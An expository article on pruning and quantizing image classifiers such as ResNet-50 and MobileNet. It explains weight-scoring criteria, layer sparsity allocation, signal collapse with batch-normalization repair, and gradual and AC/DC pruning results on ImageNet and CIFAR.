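# How far image classifiers can be pruned or quantized before top-1 accuracy falls, and why they lose so little

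## Why a small loss of accuracy is a puzzle

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. To run a network on a phone or a cheap chip, engineers often compress it by deleting many of these numbers (pruning) or storing each one less precisely (quantization). Both methods work much better than one would expect, and a network can lose most of its numbers and still label nearly as many test photographs correctly. The questions are how far compression can go before accuracy falls, and why it doesn't fall sooner.

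### What a trained classifier consists of

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the pixel values of the image, and each later layer receives the numbers that the layer before it produced. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and they differ from image to image. The weights are the numbers inside the layers, and they are the same for every image. In the simplest kind of layer, which Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, use to introduce their survey of pruning, the calculation is

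$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W x_i + b)$$

where $x_i$ is the list of incoming activations, $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. The maximum turns negative results into zero. Without some step of this kind the whole chain would amount to a single matrix multiplication, however many layers it had. Many image classifiers rely on convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights (a filter) slides across the image, so that the same few weights do their work at every position.

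The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the highest number is the prediction.

Training starts from random weights. For each image in a batch, the software computes a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The software then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process, called stochastic gradient descent, with the next batch. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and whatever the network has retained from the images must be in them, because training changes hardly anything else.

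Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the labelled one. A "point" here means one percentage point, so a fall from 76% to 75% is one point. Small shifts in the scores change the value of the loss function, but they can change top-1 accuracy only if they change which class scores highest.

### The datasets and the networks

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that produced the version in general use. This version has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and random guessing scores 0.1%. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. There are 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels private, so researchers normally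 report accuracy on the validation images, where one percentage point is 500 images.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller and easier, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Compression researchers mostly use it for a yes-or-no task, deciding whether the person is blond.

The network that recurs most often is ResNet-50. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the family it belongs to in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had noticed that stacking more layers could make a network worse even on its training images, so they used shortcut connections. These add a block's input to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so that the block needs to learn only a correction. ResNet-50 has fifty layers and about 25.6 million weights. The *resnet50* page in the manual for PyTorch, a widely used software library,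 lists a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% with a simple training recipe and 80.86% with a newer one, for the same number of weights.

*MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes MobileNet, a network for phones. To reduce computation, the network splits each convolution into a step that filters each input channel separately and a step that mixes the channels. It has 4.2 million weights and scores 70.6% on ImageNet. VGG16, an older network with 138 million weights, scores 71.5% in the same comparison.

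Vision transformers use almost no convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and fed them to the kind of network that processes words in a sentence. Its attention layers let each patch use information from every other patch. The paper's Base, Large and Huge models have 86, 307 and 632 million weights. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT-B, a version of the Base model that reaches 81.8% top-1 accuracy when trained only on ImageNet images.

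### Pruning, quantization and the storage they save

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. This effectively removes their connections, because a zero weight adds nothing to its sum, whatever activation it multiplies. The mask records which weights remain. A network with nothing removed is dense, and sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero. The most common rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Engineers can remove single weights anywhere (unstructured pruning) or whole channels, blocks or fixed patterns (structured pruning), and they usually train the network further so that the remaining weights can adjust. Around 1990, researchers pruned networks that were tiny by present standards, often to make them more accurate on new data. Interest then faded along with interest in neural networks generally. It revived in 2015, when Song Han and co-workers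 pruned large image classifiers in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*.

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Going from the usual 32 bits per weight to 8 reduces the number of possible bit patterns from about four billion to 256. A common scheme stores a whole number $q$ for each weight and one step size $s$ for a group of weights, then recovers each weight as $w \approx s \cdot q$. A weight inside the grid's range therefore moves by at most half a step. Activations can be quantized too, which affects speed more than file size. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network, using at most a small set of images for calibration, while quantization-aware training includes the rounding during training.

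For ResNet-50, with exactly 25,557,032 weights, the savings are easy to work out.

| Form of ResNet-50 | Weights kept | Storage | Size in million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32-bit | 25.56 million | 4 bytes per weight | 102.2 |
| Dense, 8-bit | 25.56 million | 1 byte per weight | 25.6 |
| 90% sparse, 32-bit | 2.56 million | 4 bytes per remaining weight, plus the mask | 13.4 |

The remaining weights of the sparse network would take 10.2 million bytes, a tenth of the original, but the computer also needs a mask that records where each weight goes. The simplest mask uses one bit for every position, kept or not, and adds 3.2 million bytes, so the network ends up about 7.6 times smaller instead of ten. Hoefler and colleagues describe encodings that need less room at high sparsity. Real file sizes agree with the first two rows of the table. The dense network's file is 97.8 MB, which matches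 102.2 million bytes if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes and a little space goes to things other than weights. PyTorch's *resnet50* entry for the 8-bit version lists a size of 24.8 MB and a top-1 accuracy of 75.92%, compared with 76.13% for the 32-bit original.

### The puzzle

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained thirty ResNet-50s at each level of sparsity. Average accuracy was 76.68% for the dense networks and 72.60% for those with 90% of their weights removed. Such a small loss is puzzling if the weights hold everything the network learned. If each weight held its own small share of that material, and no other weight duplicated it, a network with a tenth of the material should score closer to guessing than to 76%.

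A four-point loss means about 2,000 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images, or 17% more than the dense networks make. But the newer PyTorch training recipe changes ResNet-50's accuracy by more than that without removing any weights. The loss is smaller on easier tasks and with milder pruning. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026), a smaller ResNet with 80% of its weights removed scores 95.24% on CIFAR-10, against 95.27% for the dense one. Newer architectures can also be pruned with little loss, but only up to a point. A Base-size vision transformer in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) falls from 85.11% on ImageNet to 83.37% with half its weights removed, after short fine-tuning and with the best of the methods compared, and to 78.01% with 70% removed.

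Magnitude pruning removes small weights rather than random ones. In the experiments of Hooker and colleagues, it did so gradually during training, so the remaining weights had time to compensate. This makes the small loss of accuracy less surprising, but it doesn't fully explain how a network with a tenth of its weights can be nearly as accurate as the full network. Hooker and colleagues ask how networks with "radically different representations and number of parameters" (parameters are mostly weights) can have comparable scores.

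There is good evidence for the opposite intuition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on these labels. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can only memorize them. A small convolutional network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network scored between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on the training settings. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels and scored 0.11% on the validation images.

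Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can memorize any assignment of labels to $n$ images of $d$ pixel values each. The first $d$ weights reduce each image to a single number, chosen so that no two images share one. Another $n$ weights set thresholds, one just below each of these numbers, and each threshold controls a unit that switches on when an image's number exceeds it. The remaining $n$ weights, which connect these units to the output, must satisfy $n$ equations, one per image. The image with the lowest number switches on one unit, the next switches on two, and so on, so the equations can be solved one after another. For ImageNet, at the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the formula gives about 2.7 million weights, close to the 2.6 million that remain in a ResNet-50 after nine tenths of its weights are removed.

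That near-match is a coincidence and a poor basis for conclusions. The theorem concerns a purpose-built network with exact weights that gradient descent might never find, and memorizing a training set doesn't help with new photographs. The rough scale is still informative. A choice among a thousand classes takes just under ten bits, so the labels of the ImageNet training set fit into 1.6 million bytes, while the dense ResNet-50 occupies 102 million.

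*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates why the random labels make it hard to believe that a network with millions of weights is in effect a simple model. A model restricted to simple functions could not have fitted those labels, and its training error would have stayed high. The extra capacity is therefore real, but the networks presumably don't need all of it on real photographs.

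We should therefore expect some slack. But the random-label result shows how much a network could store, which doesn't imply that nine in ten weights can be removed from a particular network trained on true labels. There is no obvious reason why training would concentrate the useful information in a tenth of the weights and leave the rest unused. It could just as easily spread the information thinly over all of them, and then removing most of the weights would damage even a network with a lot of spare capacity. The puzzle is how much slack a trained classifier has and where it is.

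Researchers have offered four explanations, and more than one of them may be true.

- Most changes to the weights barely affect the output, because the loss rises steeply in only a few directions of weight space and is nearly flat in the others.
- The extra weights serve training, which finds good solutions more easily in a large network, and the finished classifier can do without them.
- Accuracy depends only weakly on size, so that a network with far fewer weights would score almost as well however one arrived at it.
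- Top-1 accuracy hides what compression changes, since a compressed network can get different images wrong, or do worse on particular kinds of image, while its overall score hardly moves.

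## How pruning removes weights, and when accuracy collapses without retraining

To prune a trained classifier, engineers score each weight by its estimated importance to the network, decide how many weights to remove from each layer, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and repair the network, usually by training it further. A heavily pruned network can regain most of its accuracy through this extra training, so testing it without the repair, or with a much weaker one, gives a better idea of how much it relied on the removed weights.

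### Scoring the weights

The obvious score for a weight is the amount by which the loss rises when that weight becomes zero. Measuring this directly would mean testing the network once per weight, or about 25 million times for ResNet-50. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, avoided this in 1989 by estimating the rise from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by

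$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $h_{ij}$ are the entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the curvature for weight $i$, which is large if the loss climbs steeply as that weight moves away from its trained value.

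Le Cun and his co-authors then made three approximations. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where every slope $g_i$ is zero. They ignored the cross terms, as if the damage from removing several weights were the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. And they dropped the higher-order terms. Only the curvature terms remain, and since setting a weight to zero means $\delta_i = -w_i$, the score is

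$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} w_i^2$$

or half the curvature times the squared weight. So a large weight can be cheap to remove if the loss is nearly flat in its direction, and a small one can be expensive. The curvatures take about as much computation as the ordinary slopes.

Le Cun and colleagues tried the score on a network for handwritten digits with 2,578 adjustable weights. The predicted loss agreed well with the measured loss until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. Beyond that, the measured loss rose faster than predicted, because the ignored cross terms mattered more with every deletion and the weights being deleted were no longer small. Deleting weights by magnitude raised the loss considerably more than deleting them by score, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart.

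Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the cross terms back in. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes the weight that does the least damage once all the other weights have shifted to compensate. Minimizing the quadratic part of $\Delta L$ under the condition that weight $q$ ends at zero gives both the score and the shift:

$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}} H^{-1} e_q$$

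where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian and $e_q$ is a vector with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. If the Hessian has no off-diagonal entries, the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage and the other weights stay where they are.

A network with three weights can show the difference. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with curvatures of 0.2, 4 and 30. The first two weights interact, with $h_{12} = 0.6$, and the third interacts with neither.

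| Weight | Value | Curvature | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Magnitude pruning would remove weight 3, which raises the loss by 0.150. Both curvature methods would remove weight 1, the largest of the three, which raises the loss by 0.025 or less. Optimal Brain Surgeon also moves weight 2 from 0.2 to 0.275, which nearly halves the increase, to 0.014. The simpler estimate goes wrong as deletions accumulate. It puts the increase from removing weights 1 and 2 together at 0.025 + 0.080 = 0.105, but their interaction adds another 0.06.

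Ranking weights by magnitude gives the same order as ranking them by a curvature-based score if every weight has the same curvature, but Hassibi and Stork found no problem on which that was true. In one nine-weight network, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining did not make up for the loss. The two rankings will still mostly agree if the weights differ in size much more than their curvatures do. The score depends on the square of the weight, so a weight ten times smaller than another needs a hundred times the curvature to get the same score.

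Magnitude and second-order criteria seem to agree in at least one ImageNet classifier. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) took three modern methods based on Optimal Brain Surgeon and used them only to choose which weights to remove from a pretrained MobileNet, without adjusting the remaining weights. Accuracy was at most about 2% better than with magnitude pruning, whereas random pruning was far worse. When they instead added the adjustment to magnitude pruning, it did about as well as the complete methods. In MobileNet, then, second-order information helped mainly in adjusting the remaining weights and hardly at all in choosing which ones to remove.

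### Dividing the removals among layers

Comparing weight magnitudes makes more sense within a layer than between layers. Many classifiers, including ResNet-50, follow each convolution with batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each channel (the activations that one filter produces) and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling every weight in the convolution and measuring the mean and deviation again would leave the network's behavior unchanged, because the division would cancel the doubling. The absolute size of a layer's weights therefore indicates little about the layer's importance. Engineers need a rule for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, and four such rules are common.

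- Uniform allocation removes the same fraction of every layer. A frequent refinement leaves the first convolution alone and keeps at least 20% of the last layer.
- Global allocation applies a single magnitude threshold to the whole network, so layers whose weights happen to be small lose the most.
- Erdős–Rényi-Kernel allocation (ERK), which comes from *Rigging the Lottery* (2019), looks only at a layer's shape and prunes big layers harder.
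- LAMP, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, introduced, rescales the magnitudes in each layer before applying a global threshold.

Under ERK, the fraction of weights that a convolution keeps is proportional to

$$\frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + k_w + k_h}{n_{\text{in}} \, n_{\text{out}} \, k_w \, k_h}$$

with $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ the numbers of input and output channels and $k_w$ and $k_h$ the width and height of the filter. A 3-by-3 convolution between 64 and 64 channels has 36,864 weights, and one between 512 and 512 channels has 2.36 million. The formula gives the smaller layer about eight times the density of the larger one.

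The LAMP score of a weight is its square divided by the sum of the squares of all weights in the layer that are at least as large, itself included. For a layer with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 1, 0.14 and 0.03. A layer with weights 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same scores, since the common factor of ten cancels. If we remove three of these six weights, global magnitude pruning takes all three from the second layer, and no signal can pass through it. LAMP takes the smallest weight from each layer and then one of the two middle ones. It keeps at least one weight in every layer until each layer has only one left, because the largest weight in each layer scores 1, the highest possible score.

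*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) defines layer collapse as the removal of every weight in a layer. It is avoidable as long as at least one weight per layer can be kept, which for a network like ResNet-50 would allow compression by a factor of roughly half a million. Common scoring rules cause it at much lower compression. In networks pruned before any training, random pruning emptied the layer with the fewest weights first, magnitude pruning emptied the widest layers, and gradient-based scores emptied the layer with the most weights. Alternating between training and pruning prevented layer collapse if each round removed few enough weights.

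Pruning can also leave a layer too thin without emptying it. Small first layers are especially vulnerable, and pruning rules treat them very differently. When Lee and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 until 3.52% of its weights remained, LAMP kept about 79% of the first layer and 62% of the last. ERK kept both layers whole, while the global threshold quickly stripped the first layer. The choice of rule can matter a great deal at extreme sparsity, even with retraining. With 1.44% of the weights left in EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, LAMP reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ERK reached 77.8%.

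### Flat, then steep

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights from a trained network at once. Saikumar and Varghese pruned a MobileNet this way, choosing weights by magnitude. The network had scored 71.96% on ImageNet. They then tried to repair it by remeasuring the means and variances for batch normalization, without changing any weights.

| Sparsity | Top-1 accuracy, no repair | With new normalization statistics | Share of the lost accuracy that returned |
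|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.16% | 71.59% | 87% |
| 50% | 62.61% | 70.48% | 84% |
| 60% | 41.94% | 67.83% | 86% |
| 70% | 6.78% | 61.54% | 84% |
| 80% | 0.11% | 43.37% | 60% |

Without retraining, removing the first 40% of the weights lowers accuracy by less than three points. Going from 60% to 70% lowers it by 35 points, and at 80% the network does no better than chance. A small ResNet on CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern, but its steep decline starts at a higher sparsity. Its accuracy falls from 91.57% to 85.24% at 60% sparsity, then to 54.01% at 80% and 11.79% at 90%.

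A sensible way to choose a sparsity from a curve like this is to prune until accuracy has dropped by a small fixed amount. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) applied this rule to nine pretrained networks with between 8 and 138 million weights, from AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, to the much newer ConvNeXt. They raised the sparsity of each network and took as its limit the highest level at which accuracy had fallen by no more than 1%. (Pruning to that limit did not significantly reduce the electricity used for training.) By the same rule, the limit would be somewhere below 40% sparsity for the unrepaired MobileNet and between 40% and 50% for the repaired one. Both are well below the 90% sparsity that ResNet-50 can reach when pruning is combined with training.

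Accuracy stays nearly flat at first partly because small weights contribute very little to a layer's output. Saikumar and Varghese show that if the incoming activations are independent and average zero, the variance of a layer's output is the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by the variance of its input. If the weights also follow a bell curve around zero and the inputs have equal variance, the smallest 40% of weights by magnitude account for about 4% of the output variance, the smallest 60% for 13%, the smallest 80% for 35% and the smallest 90% for 56%. Real activations are neither independent nor centred on zero, so these percentages are only a guide, but they rise slowly and then steeply, in the same pattern as the loss of accuracy.

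The losses also compound with depth. If each of 25 layers passes on 90% of the variance it should, the last layer receives about 7%. Batch normalization would normally correct the scale, but a finished network uses a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ stored during training:

$$z = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

After pruning, the activations $x$ vary much less than before, but the stored variance $\sigma^2$ still describes the dense network. Batch normalization therefore divides by too large a number, which shrinks an already weak signal. In later layers, all images produce nearly the same activations and so get the same label. Saikumar and Varghese call this signal collapse. At 90% sparsity, the small ResNet put more than 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images into a single class.

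### Correcting the statistics and the scales

The repair in the table runs 6,400 training images, without labels, through the pruned network and stores the new means and variances. Up to 70% sparsity, it restores about 85% of the accuracy MobileNet had lost. The effect is more striking in larger networks. At 80% sparsity, it raised ResNet-152's ImageNet accuracy from 0.9% to 68.2%, and that of ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, from about 4% to 78.9%.

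Accuracy fell close to guessing mostly because the remaining weights no longer matched the stored statistics, not because pruning had destroyed what the network learned. With a fifth of its weights, all at their original values, ResNeXt-101 classified nearly four in five images correctly once the signals had the right scale. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that detect intrusions on computer networks. Uniform pruning left the small first layer with 38 weights, and new statistics recovered 83 to 92% of the loss in the affected convolutional networks.

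Above 90% sparsity, new statistics often fall short. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, argue that the damage is too uneven, since a global threshold can leave one channel almost intact and its neighbour almost dead. Their method compares each channel's variance in the dense network, $v_d$, with its variance in the pruned one, $v_p$. Multiplying the channel's remaining weights by $\sqrt{v_d/v_p}$ would restore the original variance, but in a nearly dead channel this factor is huge and mostly amplifies noise. So they shrink the correction towards 1:

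$$\gamma = s\sqrt{v_d/v_p} + (1 - s), \qquad s = \frac{v_p}{v_p + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the median of $v_p$ over the layer's channels. Channels with a healthy signal get nearly the full correction and dying ones hardly any. The shrinkage is essential. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, new statistics alone gave 29.1%, adding the raw factors gave 29.3%, and the shrunken factors, together with a correction of the means, gave 55.6%.

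Zhan, Hu and He (2026), in *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability*, applied this repair after both ERK and LAMP, using 128 unlabelled images to set the scales and 20 small batches to renew the statistics. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). In the earlier paper on the repair method, dense networks of these types score about 93% on CIFAR-10, 75% on CIFAR-100 and 97 to 98% on Imagenette. The table shows top-1 accuracy after LAMP allocation.

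| Network and dataset | Repair | 90% sparse | 92.5% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 10.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| | Statistics | 63.9% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| | Scales and statistics | 79.9% | 66.8% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | None | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| | Statistics | 33.4% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| | Scales and statistics | 79.9% | 68.0% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
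| | Statistics | 33.7% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| | Scales and statistics | 40.1% | 26.5% | 11.0% |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | None | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.2% |
| | Statistics | 91.7% | 83.8% | 60.7% |
| | Scales and statistics | 92.9% | 88.8% | 73.1% |

Before repair, nearly every network here scores at or near chance, so accuracy at that point hardly shows how much each can recover, which varies widely. Networks can recover from much heavier pruning on an easy task than on a hard one. At 90% sparsity, ResNet-18 recovers to within about five points of a typical dense score on Imagenette, but to only about half the typical dense score on CIFAR-100.

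Accuracy also depends on the rule used to allocate sparsity across layers, but neither LAMP nor ERK is always better. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, the rescaled network scored 79.9% after LAMP and 70.2% after ERK. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, ERK scored 1.6 to 3.4 points higher than LAMP at every sparsity tested.

Much of the extra gain from rescaling in the table probably arises because 20 batches were too few to estimate the new statistics accurately, rather than because rescaling recovers information that new statistics cannot. Batch normalization with accurate new statistics cancels any change of scale in the channel that feeds it, apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$. With enough calibration images, rescaling a channel first should therefore make almost no difference. In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, the gap between the methods did narrow as the number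 of calibration batches grew. The benefit was also small on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. New statistics raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity from 2.8% to 49.75%, and rescaling added nothing in its standard form and 0.4 points in a more cautious one.

Neither repair recovers nearly as much accuracy as ordinary training. Zhan, Hu and He report that for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at 92.5% sparsity, the best rescaling reached 26.0%, whereas a single pass through the labelled training images, with the removed weights held at zero, reached 71.5%. So at these sparsities, rescaling can't fully repair the surviving weights, but a little training recovers most of the lost accuracy.

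### Is the collapse a phase transition?

An accuracy curve that stays flat and then drops resembles a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water freezing or a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. Percolation is one model of such changes. When links are removed at random from a large grid, the paths from one side to the other suddenly disappear once the density of remaining links falls to a critical value. In 2026, two groups of physicists looked for similar transitions in neural networks.

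Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, used a fully connected network with four layers and a convolutional one with five. They trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), then removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, with further training after each. Accuracy barely changed until about 98% of the connections had gone. The fully connected network collapsed with less than 1% of its connections left on MNIST, and with about 1.2% left on KMNIST. Near the collapse they fitted accuracy as

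$$A \propto (p - p_c)^{\mu}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of connections left and $p_c$ the critical fraction. In physics, very different materials can share the same exponent $\mu$, and results for one then carry over to the others. The fitted exponents were roughly consistent between the networks, but for one of the four combinations of network and dataset the data were too noisy to give a reliable value. The pattern also depended on the training between steps. Without it, accuracy fell quickly and the critical behaviour was no longer visible, so these fits don't describe the one-shot collapse of MobileNet.

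Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, removed randomly chosen neurons instead of individual weights. They used dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero, and varied its rate separately in training and testing. Their networks had two to five hidden layers and classified MNIST digits. They measured how test loss changed as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 images. More training data lowered the loss when there was little dropout, but raised it when dropout was light in training and heavy in testing. For networks trained with 10% dropout, this reversal occurred when testing removed about 60% of the neurons. Accuracy fell too gradually to show where the reversal occurred.

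The two groups disagree on the type of transition. Pesce and colleagues report an ordinary second-order transition, described by power laws. Pan and colleagues find a slightly better fit with a less common type, the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition, though their exponent was 0.8 to 1.0 instead of the standard 0.5. Both groups could be right, since they removed different things in different ways. But so far there is little reason to expect exponents from one network to apply to another, and neither paper offers a way to calculate the sparsity at which an untested network will collapse.

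The analogy has perhaps been more useful for suggesting what to measure. Extra training data can make a badly damaged network worse, which a plot of accuracy against sparsity would not have shown. One could test whether the same holds for an ImageNet classifier after one-shot weight pruning by pruning copies trained on different numbers of images.

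## How many weights ImageNet classifiers can lose when they are trained further

Pruning a classifier gradually as it trains preserves far more accuracy than pruning it in one step. Removing 80% of a ResNet-50's weights this way can lower its accuracy by about 0.2 points, and removing 90% can lower it by about 0.3 points if training lasts five times as long as usual. Above 90%, accuracy falls further, and the published figures become harder to compare because researchers count sparsity in different ways and start from dense networks of different quality.

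### Removing weights gradually

Gradual magnitude pruning spreads the removals over a single training run. Every few thousand steps, the software raises the target sparsity a little and removes the smallest weights, with ordinary training between these cuts. A common schedule, which Michael Zhu and Suyog Gupta proposed in 2017, raises the sparsity from zero at step $t_0$ to its final value $s_f$ at step $t_1$ along a cubic curve:

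$$s_t = s_f\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\right)^3\right]$$

With a target of 80%, the network is 46% sparse a quarter of the way through, 70% sparse at the halfway point and 79% sparse at three quarters. Most of the pruning therefore happens early, while many weights are dispensable, and the cuts get smaller as each becomes riskier. Increasing sparsity linearly can also work, at least on an easy dataset. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* used a linear schedule for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the dense network's from 70% to 85% sparsity.

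*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) set the early benchmark for ImageNet. It trained ResNet-50 at six sparsities from 50% to 98%, and the dense networks averaged 76.69% top-1 accuracy over three runs. It also tested two more elaborate methods. Variational dropout learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that tolerate the most. $\ell_0$ regularization adds a penalty to the loss for every nonzero weight. Both had worked well on small datasets, but hundreds of attempts with $\ell_0$ regularization never produced a useful sparse ResNet-50, because the network either kept all its weights or became about as inaccurate as guessing.

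Variational dropout at first matched or beat magnitude pruning, especially at the highest sparsities. This was probably because it removed fewer weights from the first and last layers, while magnitude pruning removed the same fraction from every layer. At 98% sparsity, pruning every layer equally left the first convolution with 188 weights, on average fewer than three for each of its 64 filters, and only one of the many settings tried finished training without numerical errors.

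Gale and colleagues left the first layer dense, which barely lowers overall sparsity because that layer holds 0.037% of the weights. They also pruned the last layer to only 80% and trained for 50% longer. Magnitude pruning then beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities. At 80% sparsity, the network scored 76.52%, 0.17 points below the dense network, or about 85 more mistakes on the validation images. With the same method, accuracy fell by 1.53 points to 75.16% at 90% sparsity, and by 3.98 points to 72.71% at 95%. All of these networks were pruned during training, and training again from random weights with the final mask gave worse results.

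### Alternating sparse and dense phases

In gradual pruning, a weight that has fallen below the threshold is unlikely to return, even if it would have become useful later. *AC/DC* (Peste, Iofinova and colleagues, 2021), short for Alternating Compressed/DeCompressed training, introduced a method that gives removed weights repeated chances to return. After a short warm-up that trains all the weights, a sparse phase keeps the largest weights, sets the others to zero and trains only the remaining ones for about five epochs (passes through the training images). A dense phase then trains all the weights for about five more epochs. Each new sparse phase ranks the weights again, so a weight that has grown can replace one that has shrunk. Training ends with a sparse phase.

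The method descends from iterative hard thresholding, an older algorithm that follows every training step with a cut:

$$\theta_{t+1} = T_k\big(\theta_t - \eta\, \nabla f(\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $f$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size, and $T_k$ keeps the $k$ largest weights and zeroes the rest. Peste and colleagues proved a guarantee for a version of this algorithm. If some network with only $k^*$ nonzero weights reaches the lowest possible loss, the algorithm gets close to that loss with $k = C k^* (\beta/\alpha)^2$ weights, where $C$ is a constant. The number $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, and $\alpha$ sets how large the gradient must be while the loss is still high. If $\beta$ is ten times $\alpha$, the guarantee needs at least $100 C k^*$ weights. The theorem makes the alternation look reasonable, but we can't use it to predict a safe sparsity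 for ResNet-50 because $k^*$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown for that network.

In an ordinary run of 100 epochs, ResNet-50 trained with AC/DC reached 75.03% top-1 accuracy at 90% sparsity, 73.14% at 95% and 68.44% at 98%, compared with 76.8% for the dense network. WoodFisher, a modern relative of Optimal Brain Surgeon that starts from a finished network, loses about as much accuracy at 90% sparsity. At 98%, it loses 11.46 percentage points, compared with 8.36 for AC/DC. In theory, AC/DC also usually needs only 45 to 65% of the computation of dense training.

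AC/DC alternates between a dense and a sparse version of one network, which let Peste and colleagues compare how readily each memorizes. They gave a small number of training images wrong labels. The network easily learned these labels in the dense phases, but in the sparse phases it often assigned the images to their true classes. Removing weights thus seems to reduce a network's capacity to memorize exceptions sooner than its capacity to recognize ordinary members of a class. Peste and colleagues suggest that dense networks may owe part of their small advantage in accuracy to memorizing images that are hard to classify.

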